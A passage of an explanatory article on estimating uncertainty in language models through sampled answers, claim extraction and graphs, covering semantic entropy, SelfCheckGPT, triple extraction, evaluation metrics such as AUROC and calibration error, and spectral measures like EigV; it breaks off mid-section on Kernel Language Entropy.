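# Graphs of claims as a basis for estimating uncertainty in language models

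## Measuring uncertainty by sampling several answers

Uncertainty estimation for language models means assigning each output a number that rises with the chance that the output is wrong. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, state false claims as fluently as true ones, so readers can't easily tell them apart by the wording. One family of estimators asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers disagree. Graph-based methods belong to this family. They break the answers into small factual claims, link those claims to one another or to the answers that contain them, and measure disagreement on the resulting graph.

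### Why repeated answers carry information

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one of them. When a setting called temperature is near zero, the software almost always draws the most probable token, and when it is 1, the software draws according to the computed probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce a different complete output, called a response or sample, on every run.

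*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses two unfinished sentences to explain why this variation is informative. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training data often mentioned him puts most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the probability is spread over many professions, and whichever one the model generates is likely to be wrong. Twenty continuations of the Messi sentence will mostly agree, while twenty of the Smith sentence will vary. The amount of variation estimates how spread out the model's probabilities are, using only the generated text.

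Many commercial models expose only their text, not the probabilities they assign to words. A method that needs only the text is called a black-box method. Manakul and colleagues tried using probabilities from other models instead, scoring GPT-3's sentences with several open models. Some of these models did little better than random guessing at finding false sentences, probably because a word that is natural in one model's style can be improbable in another's.

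Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, that uncertainty has no ground truth of its own. Researchers test an uncertainty score by how well it predicts something that does have one, usually whether the answer is correct. Practical uses mostly need only a ranking in which wrong items tend to score higher than right ones. With such a ranking, a system can decline to answer its most uncertain questions, send them to a search engine, or delete the most uncertain statements from a draft.

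Sampling can only find errors that vary from run to run. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues call these errors confabulations in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. If a model repeats the same error every time, sampling can't distinguish it from a correct answer. Sebastian Farquhar said in a University of Oxford news release (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

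### Strings, embeddings and entailment

The simplest way to compare several answers is to count the words they share. Exact match tests whether two answers are identical. ROUGE-L, a measure from research on automatic summarization, is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) averages ROUGE-L over all pairs of sampled answers to get a baseline score.

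Manakul and colleagues instead pool the samples with the response under test, count how often each n-gram (a run of n consecutive words) occurs, and turn the counts into probabilities. A sentence's score is the negative logarithm of the probability of its rarest n-gram. With single words, this method detects rare words, so a birthplace that appears in only one of twenty-one responses is suspicious. The single-word version needs the least computation of their variants and works better than one would expect from such a crude method. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later framework, counts words with nearly parallel vectors together, so that a close synonym no longer looks rare.

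Measures that compare strings can underrate the similarity of answers that mean the same thing, such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "France's capital is Paris". They can also overrate the similarity of answers such as "G12C" and "G12D", which differ by one character but name different targets.

Embeddings can match paraphrases. An embedding model maps a text to a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) adds one to this cosine and halves the result, so that it runs from 0 to 1. BERTScore, a related measure, pairs each token of one text with the most similar token of the other. Both measures can give the two sentences about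 Paris a high similarity score. They are much less suited to the sotorasib case, because embeddings mostly record what a text is about, and two sentences that differ only in a date or a code are still about the same thing.

Comparing when two answers would be true is a better way to tell whether they mean the same thing. Text A entails text B if B must be true whenever A is true. A natural language inference (NLI) model is a classifier that labels a pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Kuhn and colleagues count two answers as equivalent only if each entails the other. They first attach the question to both answers, because "Paris" on its own is not a claim. To check the classifier, they labelled 300 generated answers by hand. The classifier matched their labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% of the time on CoQA, whose questions are about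 a supplied passage.

Mutual entailment is sometimes too strict a test. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put the two answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged the question.

### Semantic entropy

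Kuhn and colleagues turned this test into an uncertainty score. Their procedure samples M answers and takes them in order. Each answer joins an existing cluster if it is equivalent to that cluster's first member, and otherwise starts a new one. Ten answers need at most 45 pairwise comparisons, usually far fewer. The probability of a meaning c, given the question x, is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers in its cluster, and semantic entropy is the entropy of the distribution over meanings:

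SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x), summed over all clusters c.

"Semantic Uncertainty" gives the example of a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these are treated as three different strings, and 0.33 if the two Paris answers are merged.

The original version needs token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues added a discrete version that replaces p(c | x) with the share of samples in each cluster, which makes the method black-box, and they found that it performed about as well. If ten answers split 7 to 3 between two clusters, the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It is 0 if all ten fall in one cluster and ln 10, or 2.30, if each has a different meaning. The entropy is computed for the question as a whole, so it is 0.61 whether the answer shown to the user came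 from the cluster of seven or the cluster of three.

Sampled answers vary more in meaning when the model is wrong. On TriviaQA, Kuhn and colleagues found an average of 3.89 distinct meanings among ten samples when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right.

How to sample is less settled. Kuhn and colleagues got their best rankings at a temperature of 0.5, which kept the samples varied enough to be informative without making them too inaccurate. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and found that the method was not very sensitive to such details. Manakul and colleagues drew twenty samples and found that each additional sample helped less, while Bouchard and colleagues, who checked sentences and claims against sampled responses, gained almost nothing beyond five. However, small samples miss rare meanings, and Liang and colleagues cite work showing that the usual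 estimators underestimate semantic entropy.

### Why long answers need more than one score

Take two invented responses to a request for a few facts about the musician Robert Smith:

- "Robert Smith is the singer of The Cure, a band from Crawley. Its first album, *Three Imaginary Boys*, came out in 1982."
- "The Cure, whose singer is Robert Smith, formed in Crawley. The band's debut, *Three Imaginary Boys*, appeared in 1979."

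The album came out in 1979. The response with the wrong year also correctly states who sings, where the band is from and what the debut is called. Clustering by mutual entailment puts the two responses in separate clusters because the years conflict, which gives the highest entropy possible for two samples. The reader learns that something is wrong but has to distrust all four statements equally. Cosine similarity would probably make the opposite error and miss the wrong year, since the texts are nearly alike.

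More samples make the clustering worse. Ten long responses will rarely contain exactly the same facts, so they tend to form ten clusters, with an entropy of 2.30 whatever the topic. A score that is always at its maximum can't be used to rank responses by uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar problem in biographies written by GPT-4. A regenerated sentence might describe the person's family one time and profession the next, but this difference in the choice of facts is weak evidence of uncertainty about any of them. To address this, they extracted factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, sampled three new answers to every question, and averaged the semantic entropy over each claim's questions.

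Manakul and colleagues had already moved below the level of the response. SelfCheckGPT takes one main response, generated at temperature zero, and scores each of its sentences against twenty further samples drawn at temperature 1. Five variants differ in the comparison: BERTScore, n-grams, multiple-choice questions generated from the response, an NLI model, or a prompt to another language model. The NLI variant computes, for each sample, the contradiction probability relative to entailment and contradiction alone, and averages it over the samples:

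S(i) = (1/N) Σ exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c)).

Here i is the sentence, N is the number of samples, and z_c and z_e are the classifier's raw outputs for contradiction and entailment. In the prompt variant, the question is whether the sample supports the sentence. Yes counts as 0, no as 1 and any other answer as 0.5.

The two variants treat omissions differently. If a sample never mentions the album, the correct answer to the prompt is "no", so the omission counts against the sentence. The NLI formula discards the neutral label, so the sample's score depends on whether entailment or contradiction is stronger, even though both signals are weak. This difference matters because long responses often omit details.

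Sentences are also still too coarse, a limitation that Manakul and colleagues acknowledge. "Its first album, *Three Imaginary Boys*, came out in 1982" has a true title and a false year. The natural unit is the atomic claim, a short statement carrying one piece of information that can be true or false by itself. With claims as the unit, the sampling idea takes a very simple form, which Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, write as

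SC(c) = (1/N) Σ 1[r_i ⇒ c].

The term in brackets is 1 if response r_i entails claim c and 0 otherwise. The support count is the share of sampled responses that entail the claim. In the two responses about Robert Smith, the claim that The Cure comes from Crawley has a support count of 1, and each of the two years has a support count of 0.5.

### Three different graphs

After splitting the answers into separate pieces, one can represent the relations between the pieces as a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. Papers use "semantic graph" and similar names for three objects that have little else in common.

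| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Built from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph over answers | Whole short answers, or clusters of equivalent ones | Similarity, implication or contradiction between answers | All samples together |
| Claim-response graph | Claims on one side, responses on the other | A response entails a claim | All samples together |
| Answer graph | Entities or claims | The relations among them | A single response |

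The graph over answers relaxes the clustering used in semantic entropy. Clustering must label every pair of answers as matching or not, and it assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. According to Liang and colleagues, graph methods drop that assumption and allow edges to have weights, such as the NLI model's probability of entailment, or directions. In the BSkyB case, an arrow would run from "1 October 1998" to "1998" but not back. This records that the first answer is a more precise form of the second, which clustering can't represent.

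A claim-response graph has a node for each response and each claim, and an edge joins a response to every claim it entails. Jiang and colleagues build the graph by sampling responses, having a language model split them into claims and merge duplicates, and then checking whether each response entails each claim. The two Robert Smith responses produce five claims (singer, origin, title, 1982, 1979) and eight edges. A claim's support count is its number of edges divided by the number of responses. No edge joins two claims, so the graph does not show that the two years exclude each other.

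The answer graph represents the content of one response. It is usually built from triples, which are facts written as (head, relation, tail), for example (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure). The response with the wrong year becomes a graph whose nodes are Robert Smith, The Cure, Crawley, *Three Imaginary Boys* and 1982, with an edge for each stated relation. The graph of the other response differs only in the year linked to the album. Methods that use answer graphs estimate uncertainty by comparing whole graphs.

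### How researchers judge a score

Every evaluation needs labels showing which items are wrong, and studies obtain them in different ways. Kuhn and colleagues count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L overlap with the reference answer exceeds 0.3. Manakul and colleagues had people annotate 1,908 sentences from 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3. Bouchard and colleagues use a language model to compare each claim with a Wikipedia article. Liang and colleagues object that papers often compare their results while leaving this choice implicit.

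**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong item gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two false claims score 0.9 and 0.4, and three true ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The false claim scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a false and a true claim, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Farquhar and colleagues report an average of 0.790 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of model and dataset. They also report rejection accuracy, which is the share of the remaining answers that are correct after the system refuses the questions it is most uncertain about. This is closer to what a user would notice.

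**AUPRC** is the area under the precision-recall curve. To draw the curve, we flag items as false one by one, starting with the highest score. Precision is the share of flagged items that are false, and recall is the share of all false items flagged so far. AUPRC summarizes precision over all levels of recall. Random flagging has a precision equal to the share of false items in the data, so the chance level depends on the dataset.

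An AUPRC is close to meaningless without its base rate. In the annotated GPT-3 passages, 1,392 of the 1,908 sentences contained something false, so random scores reach an AUPRC of 72.96 out of 100 for finding false sentences. The NLI variant of Manakul and colleagues' method reaches 92.50. The same variant gets 66.08 for finding true sentences, where chance is 27.04, and 45.17 on the harder task of finding seriously wrong sentences in passages that are not fabricated throughout, where chance is 29.72. Comparing AUPRCs between two models with different error rates is risky even on the same questions. In the biographies that Bouchard and colleagues collected, for example, about 21% of GPT-4o's claims were false and about 35% of GPT-4o-mini's.

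**Correlation with factuality** applies to whole responses. The evaluator averages the uncertainty scores and the factuality labels of each response's sentences or claims, then correlates the two averages across responses. Pearson correlation measures how close the relation is to a straight line, while Spearman correlation uses only the rank order. Either can be high even if the method is poor at locating errors within a response.

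**Calibration error** measures how far confidence differs from the share of claims that are true. Of the claims with a confidence of 0.9, for example, nine in ten should be true. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts claims into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share that is true, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of claims in it. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one.

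A method can rank claims well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving every confidence score leaves the AUROC unchanged but ruins the calibration. Bouchard and colleagues found that claim-level scores rarely had an ECE below 0.1. PageRank, which scores a claim by how often a random walk over the claim-response graph lands on it, was among their better rankers, but its ECE stayed above 0.6. This is probably because PageRank values sum to 1 over all the nodes, so the average in a graph of forty nodes is 0.025, which shouldn't be read as a 2.5% chance of being true. Kuhn and colleagues avoid calibration measures for free-form answers because calculating them would require the total probability of every possible wording of the correct answer.

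## Turning text into claims, triples and graphs

Claim-response graphs and answer graphs both require converting text into separate pieces. In current systems, a prompted language model usually does this. Its mistakes and wording choices enter the graph along with the content of the response, so they affect every uncertainty score computed afterwards.

### From a paragraph to a graph

Take this invented paragraph as the response:

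"Mara Lindqvist founded the Harbour Museum in 1998. It did not charge for admission until 2005, when the city cut its grant by 40%. She probably resigned because of the cut, and Tom Reed succeeded her."

The first step is to split it into atomic claims. One possible result is:

1. Mara Lindqvist founded the Harbour Museum.
2. The founding took place in 1998.
3. It did not charge for admission before 2005.
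4. It began to charge for admission in 2005.
5. The city cut its grant by 40%.
6. The cut came in 2005.
7. She probably resigned because of the cut.
8. Tom Reed succeeded her.

Claim 7 could be split further, but it's ambiguous whether "probably" applies to the resignation or only to the reason for it. An extractor's output of "She probably resigned" reflects the first reading.

When a sentence is split well into claims, the claims cover everything in it, add nothing and can't be split further. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, illustrate this with a sentence that calls Charles Babbage a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic. If the claims leave out that he was a food critic, they don't cover the whole sentence. Adding that he was an engineer is also an error, even though it's true, because the sentence doesn't mention it. "Babbage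 was a philosopher and food critic" should be split further because it joins two claims.

Researchers disagree about how finely to split text into claims. Wanner and colleagues follow Bertrand Russell's idea that an atomic fact gives one property of a thing or one relation between things. The prompt in *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) keeps several objects in one claim if they share a subject and verb. Under that rule, "The museum owns a ship, a lighthouse and a crane" is one claim instead of three.

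This choice changes the support counts. Suppose every sample mentions the ship and the lighthouse, but only half mention the crane. The separate claims have support counts of 1, 1 and 0.5. The combined claim has 0.5, because only responses that include all three objects entail it.

Extractors can also correct errors without being asked to. To prevent this, the prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) requires the extractor to copy each claim as written, however implausible. Silent corrections would be especially harmful to sampling methods, because changing a wrong year to the right one in some samples removes the disagreement these methods measure. The same prompt limits the list to ten claims or four per sentence, whichever is fewer, so some facts in a long response may never be compared.

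The next step is decontextualisation, which rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. All the claims above except the first need rewriting, because "it", "she" and "the cut" refer to something elsewhere in the paragraph. Claim 8 becomes "Tom Reed succeeded Mara Lindqvist". An extractor might also add "as director of the Harbour Museum", which is plausible but not stated in the paragraph.

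*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compares how several fact-checking systems split text into claims and rewrite them. SAFE, Molecular Facts and DnDScore rewrite the claims after splitting, while Factcheck-GPT and VeriScore do both at once. *MaxIM* (2026) also uses a single prompt for both. The systems also differ in what they add. SAFE replaces pronouns and phrases such as "the museum", Molecular Facts and DnDScore try to add just enough detail to identify the entity, and VeriScore focuses on time and place.

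Too much context makes a claim less atomic. If the extractor writes "Mara Lindqvist, who founded the Harbour Museum in 1998, resigned", a sample that dates the founding to 1997 does not entail the claim. The resignation then looks uncertain even though every sample mentions it.

Claim-response graphs can use these sentences directly, while systems that build answer graphs usually also extract entities and relations. *KEA Explain* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) uses a language model to find the entities (people, organisations, places, dates and so on), give all mentions of the same entity one name, and then identify the relations between them. *FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) uses three prompts. The first produces a list of the entities in the whole response, the second produces a list of the types of relation among them, and the third uses both lists to turn each sentence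 into triples.

Many systems put a few worked examples in these prompts. According to *TRIAGE* (TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer, 2026), examples improve precision and formatting, but they also lead the model to produce too many relations that resemble the examples and to miss valid ones that don't.

For the sample paragraph, the triples might be:

- (Mara Lindqvist, founded, Harbour Museum)
- (Harbour Museum, founded in, 1998)
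- (Harbour Museum, began charging admission in, 2005)
- (City, cut grant of, Harbour Museum)
- (Mara Lindqvist, resigned from, Harbour Museum)
- (Tom Reed, succeeded, Mara Lindqvist)

Linking the triples into an answer graph is mechanical, since triples that name the same entity share a node. The graph has six nodes and six edges, and five of the edges connect to the Harbour Museum. It leaves out the 40%, the date of the cut, the word "probably" and the reason for the resignation. It also contains the claim that Lindqvist resigned from the museum, which the original paragraph only implies.

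### What each format keeps

A more careful extractor could have kept some of these details, but a triple holds only one relation and two entities. Other formats can hold more. A dependency tree links each word of a sentence to the word it grammatically depends on. Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) represents a sentence's meaning as a graph of concepts, with labelled roles such as agent, time and quantity.

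| Format | Negation and hedging | Dates and quantities | Cause and order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-language claims | Survive if the extractor copies the words | Survive, sometimes as separate claims | Survive only if both events stay in one claim |
| Triples | Fit only inside a name, as in "did not charge" | Can be the tail of a triple, but are hard to attach to another fact | Can link two entities, but not two facts |
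| Triples with qualifiers | Can go into a qualifier | Attach to the triple they modify | Can go into a qualifier |
| Dependency trees | Remain as words | Remain as words | Remain within a sentence |
| AMR | Have their own markers or concepts | Have their own nodes | Remain within a sentence, though tense disappears |

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with triples using a sentence that gives France's population as 64.5 million in 2026, excluding overseas departments. RefChecker, a system based on triples, extracts one triple for the number, one for the year and one for the exclusion. It connects them by using the phrase "France's population of 64.5 million" as the head of the second and third. If another sample gives 64.6 million, all three triples change, and an exact comparison counts three disagreements even though the samples differ only in the population figure.

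VeriScore puts the same information into one sentence, so a wrong year makes the whole claim wrong. TriQua keeps (France, has population of, 64.5 million) as a base triple and attaches the year and the exclusion as separate qualifiers. A checker can then mark the year as wrong and the rest as right. In biographies written by ChatGPT, 44% of the facts that TriQua extracted had at least one qualifier. However, a qualifier can only modify the base triple, so TriQua has no proper way to represent a condition on another condition.

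Liu and colleagues also measured how often the source text entails an extracted fact, using two language models as judges. On the biographies, all three systems scored above 99% with both judges. LongFact is a set of prompts about subjects such as business, psychology and virology. On GPT-4's answers to these prompts, the judges accepted 92.9% and 90.6% of RefChecker's triples, 97.0% and 95.7% of VeriScore's sentences, and 98.5% and 98.1% of TriQua's facts. Triples seem to work well for facts such as who played for which club, but less well for abstract explanations.

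RefChecker also extracted only 5,198 facts from the LongFact answers, compared with VeriScore's 10,686. The units differ in size, so the gap doesn't measure omissions directly, but it suggests that the triples left out a lot. VeriScore's sentences were the most self-contained, but they sometimes included context that the source didn't support.

Dependency trees contain only the words of the sentence, which prevents some invented content. Wanner and colleagues tested PredPatt, which uses these trees to find predicates and their arguments. Its output was often ungrammatical, so they had a language model rewrite the fragments as sentences. The method turned "civil rights" into "Rights are civil", and a sentence about John Nash's two degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Trees also preserve differences that a comparison of meaning should ignore, such as the difference between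 "The city cut the grant" and "The grant was cut by the city".

AMR gives those two sentences the same graph and marks "not" explicitly, so it looks better suited to comparing answers. However, standard AMR describes one sentence at a time, so connecting "she" to Mara Lindqvist in an earlier sentence takes another step, and an automatic AMR parser introduces errors. The comparisons by Wanner and by Liu do not include AMR, so they do not show whether the extra detail would outweigh the parsing errors.

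### Matching the same fact in two extractions

The alignment problem is that even complete extractions may state the same fact in different words. For example, one sample may produce (Mara Lindqvist, founded, Harbour Museum) and another (M. Lindqvist, established, the museum). All three parts differ, so the triples would not match in an exact comparison.

The problem also arises within a single graph. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues describe a film graph in which "Christopher Nolan" and "Chris Nolan" are separate nodes, so no path connects *Inception* and *Interstellar*, although Nolan directed both.

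One solution is to accept approximate matches. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues adopt a measure that compares the embeddings of the two heads, the two relations and the two tails, and averages the three similarities. This matches "founded" with "established", but it penalizes an error in a single part too little. For (album, released in, 1982) and (album, released in, 1979), the first two similarities are 1, so the average is at least 2/3 unless the two years have a negative similarity. A threshold low enough to match paraphrases could also match the wrong year.

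Haskins and Adams instead cluster the labels of two graphs by embedding and give each cluster one name. They chose the distance threshold, 0.35, by trying values on hand-made tests and on the benchmarks they used for evaluation. In their example, "capital of France" and "Paris" end up in the same cluster, which helps if both phrases refer to the city. But if a response contains the triple (Paris, is, capital of France), its head and tail now have the same label, and the graph no longer records that Paris is the capital of France.

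Extraction can also keep names consistent across responses. In free extraction, the language model chooses names separately for each response. Sawczyn and colleagues contrast this with constrained extraction, in which the first response supplies a fixed vocabulary. They extract triples from that response and include all its entity and relation names in the extraction prompt for every further sample. A fact that appears in two samples should then have the same form in both, without an alignment step. Their simplest score counts exact matches.

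Sawczyn and colleagues found that the language model used names outside the initial lists even when the prompt prohibited this. They therefore add every name in the first response's triples to the lists before processing the samples, which improved their results.

A fixed vocabulary also makes it harder to record disagreement. If the first response dates an album to 1982 and a sample dates it to 1979, "1979" may not be in the vocabulary. The extractor can leave the fact out, write 1979 anyway, or write 1982 instead. The first two correctly reduce support for 1982, but the third records agreement that isn't in the text.

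The method also favours the first response, because facts that appear only in other samples may have no suitable names. This matters little for scoring the first response's claims, but more for comparing all the answer graphs with one another.

### Variation that comes from the extractor

Yuan, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *KG-UQ*, build a graph from each sampled response and measure how far the graphs differ. They show how hard consistent extraction is with a sentence that a language model wrote about the life of the criminal Botak Chin. They find four statements in it:

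1. His life changed drastically.
2. He turned to crime at the age of 20.
3. He started with petty thefts.
4. He moved on to armed robbery.

An extractor may miss some of the four statements, and its output varies from run to run. The third might come out as "He began to steal petty things", which means the same but produces a different triple. Details from the original sentence are also lost. The third statement omits that the thefts coincided with the drastic change in his life, and the fourth omits that the escalation was gradual.

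TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues define a measure of this instability, called extraction consistency. It runs the extractor several times on the same text. For each pair of runs, it divides the number of triples they share by the number of distinct triples in the two runs together, and then it averages over all pairs:

EC = (2 / k(k − 1)) Σ |Eᵢ ∩ Eⱼ| / |Eᵢ ∪ Eⱼ|, summed over all pairs i < j.

Here k is the number of runs and Eᵢ is the set of triples from run i. If one run on the Botak Chin sentence finds all four statements, while a second omits the first and rewords the third, the runs share two of five distinct statements and the consistency is 0.4. The extractor could also produce these two results when the sentence appears word for word in two sampled responses. The graphs would then differ on three of the five statements, and a method that compares graphs would count this as uncertainty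 in the language model, even though the model wrote the same sentence twice.

Approximate matching would reduce the effect of the rewording, but it can't restore the missing statement. Haskins and Adams, like Sawczyn and colleagues, set the extractor's temperature to zero, which makes repeated runs on identical text much more alike. But sampled responses are rarely identical, and a small change in wording can still make the extractor split a sentence differently or choose another relation. A useful control would be to run the extractor several times on one response, or on several paraphrases of it, and compare the resulting variation with the variation between samples. If the two are about equal, the graphs contain little information about the language model's uncertainty.

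Yuan and colleagues say they know of no graph-building method that extracts complete and identical information every time. In their experiments, the graph step improved results with some language models and worsened them with others, and they attribute the losses to unstable extraction.

Methods that leave the samples as text avoid part of this problem. In a claim-response graph, the entailment check uses the full text of each response, so a fact that the extractor misses in one response but finds in another can still be linked to both. Sawczyn and colleagues have a variant that compares the first response's triples with the text of the samples, so only that response needs extraction.

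### How the split changes factuality scores

Researchers have studied decomposition most closely in factuality evaluation, where they check claims against a reference instead of against other samples. The best-known metric, FActScore (Min et al., 2023), splits a text into atomic claims and reports the percentage supported by a source such as Wikipedia.

Wanner and colleagues computed this score for 6,000 existing biographies, 500 from each of twelve language models, and changed only the decomposition method. The table shows averages over the twelve models.

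| Decomposition method | Claims per biography | Claims that the original sentence supports | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from WiCE, an entailment dataset | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% |
| Prompt that includes a dependency tree | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% |
| Original FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| Prompt by Chen and colleagues | 32.9 | 97.2% | 34.9% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |
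| Prompt by Wanner and colleagues | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% |

The last prompt produces more than twice as many claims as the first, yet the score is the same. Excluding PredPatt, the average scores differ by only 2.3 percentage points. But the range is wider for GPT-4's biographies, where the prompted methods give scores from 51.1% to 56.1%. PredPatt ranks ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B slightly above GPT-4, which comes first under every other method.

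The examples in the prompt seem to matter more than the instructions. The FActScore prompt and Chen and colleagues' prompt have different instructions but the same examples, and their results are almost equal. Wanner and colleagues used a similar instruction with examples they had split much further by hand, and got about ten more claims per biography.

DecompScore compares methods of splitting text into claims by counting how many claims per biography are supported by the sentence they came from. The prompt introduced with it scores highest, at 42.3 supported claims per biography. Thorough splitting raises the score, but repetition can too. For example, an extractor might turn a sentence about Nash's education into "Nash earned a degree", "Nash earned a degree in mathematics" and "Nash earned a degree in mathematics in 1948". The sentence supports all three, but they overlap, and a wrong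 detail that appears in several claims is counted several times.

Liu and colleagues reduce such repetition by counting identical triples and qualifiers once. In their example, a sentence about two trophies that Ronaldo won while playing for Corinthians, the club's name would otherwise enter the score twice. In one comparison with human factuality scores, this change lowered the average error from 0.085 to 0.082. Scoring each triple together with its qualifiers as a single claim raised the error to 0.092.

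These differences are small, and the format hardly affects the ranking of whole biographies. Across five language models, the scores from RefChecker, VeriScore and TriQua all correlated with human scores at between 0.86 and 0.91. However, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that biographies are an easy case for triples.

Splitting short claims can make results worse. Liu and colleagues tested the three systems on CLEARFACTS, a collection of claims that come with evidence, and measured F1, which combines precision and recall. Checking each claim whole gave 86.2%, compared with 85.9% for TriQua, 83.6% for VeriScore and 81.1% for RefChecker. With a smaller language model, the gap between whole-claim checking and TriQua grew to about four points. A claim is rejected if any of its parts is rejected, so each extra part adds another chance of error.

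Liu and colleagues cite a similar finding from *Decomposition Dilemmas*, by Hu, Long and Wang (2025), who attribute the damage to extraction errors that carry over into later steps. They distinguish errors of missing context, ambiguity, excessive splitting and altered meaning. Splitting can help long answers more than short ones, but these errors can affect long answers too.

### Measured errors and failed extractions

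Most measured error rates for plain-language claims are low. Bouchard and colleagues checked 410 claims from fifteen responses by hand. Only one misstated the response, and another 13 (3.2%) needed surrounding context to make sense. The sample of responses was small, and two of the authors did the checking.

Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding every claim that the original sentence doesn't support, which can remove many of the remaining errors. With their own prompt, this removed an average of only 1.2 of 43.5 claims, but it raised the FActScore of ChatGPT's biographies from 48.2% to 55.8%. The same check works for triples if one first writes them out as sentences. It can't recover facts that the extractor left out.

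When a system can't extract any triples from a text, it still has to return a score. *Graphing the Truth* (Agrawal, 2025) counted every such failure as a hallucination. Its triple-based system, tested on detecting summaries that misrepresent a news article, reached a balanced accuracy of 53%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rates for faithful and unfaithful summaries, so guessing gives 50%. GraphEval, the earlier triple-based system that Agrawal extended, had reported 71.5%. Agrawal's simpler alternative, which used whole sentences with resolved pronouns and one neighbouring sentence on each side, reached 70%.

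Agrawal thinks the way failures were handled is a likely cause of the poor result, but the experiment didn't test this separately, and the new system differed from GraphEval in other ways. Sawczyn and colleagues give a sentence with no extracted facts a neutral score of 0.5, so a failed extraction counts neither for nor against the sentence.

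## Logical relations among short answers

A short answer to a factual question usually makes only one claim, so a graph can use whole answers as its nodes without first extracting claims from them. Most of these graphs record only how similar two answers are. A few also record when one answer implies another or when two answers can't both be true.

### Similarity as a matter of degree

*Generating with Confidence* (Lin et al., 2023) introduced several measures that later papers build on. An NLI model first estimates, for every pair of sampled answers, the probability a_ij that answer i entails answer j. The edge between them then gets the average of the two directions as its weight, as *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (2025) explains:

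w_ij = (a_ij + a_ji) / 2.

The simplest measure, Deg, uses the degree of each answer, which is the sum of its weights, including a weight of 1 to itself. *LUQ* (2024) writes it as

U_Deg = trace(m − D) / m²,

where m is the number of answers and D is a matrix with the degrees on its diagonal. This equals 1 minus the average similarity over all m² ordered pairs. If ten answers split 7 to 3 between two unrelated meanings, 49 + 9 of the 100 pairs match, so the score is 0.42. For a 9 to 1 split, it is 0.18.

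EigV instead estimates the number of different meanings. It uses the graph Laplacian, L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), where W holds the edge weights and I is the identity matrix. The eigenvalues λ_k of this matrix show how close the graph is to falling apart into separate pieces. In an unweighted graph, as *Position* (2026) points out, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of pieces with no edges between them. The score is

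U_EigV = Σ max(0, 1 − λ_k).

If answers match perfectly within groups and not at all between them, each group adds 1 to EigV, so EigV equals the number of clusters. Partial similarity between groups makes EigV fractional. In the BSkyB example, suppose that five samples say "1998" and five say "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the edges between the two groups have a weight of about 0.5. The eigenvalues are then 0, 2/3 and eight 1s, and EigV is 1.33, which is between the values for one meaning and two unrelated meanings. Semantic entropy treats the groups as unrelated and gives 0.69, the maximum for two clusters.

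EigV does not depend on how many samples express each meaning. When ten samples split between two unrelated meanings, EigV is 2 whether the split is 9 to 1 or 5 to 5, whereas Deg rises from 0.18 to 0.5.

A third measure, eccentricity, uses the Laplacian's eigenvectors for the k smallest eigenvalues as coordinates, which place similar answers close together. The question's uncertainty grows with the answers' distances from their average position, and each answer's own distance gives a confidence for that answer. Deg can also score single answers, by their degrees. Both measures therefore have an advantage over semantic entropy, which scores only the whole question. Lin and colleagues concede that the raw confidences are hard to interpret, but found that a simple calibration step made them reflect the probability of a correct answer.

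Kernel Language Entropy (KLE), which Nikitin and colleagues proposed in 2024, turns the graph into an entropy. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) gives the calculation, which starts from a simpler Laplacian, L = D − W, and computes

K = exp(−tL).

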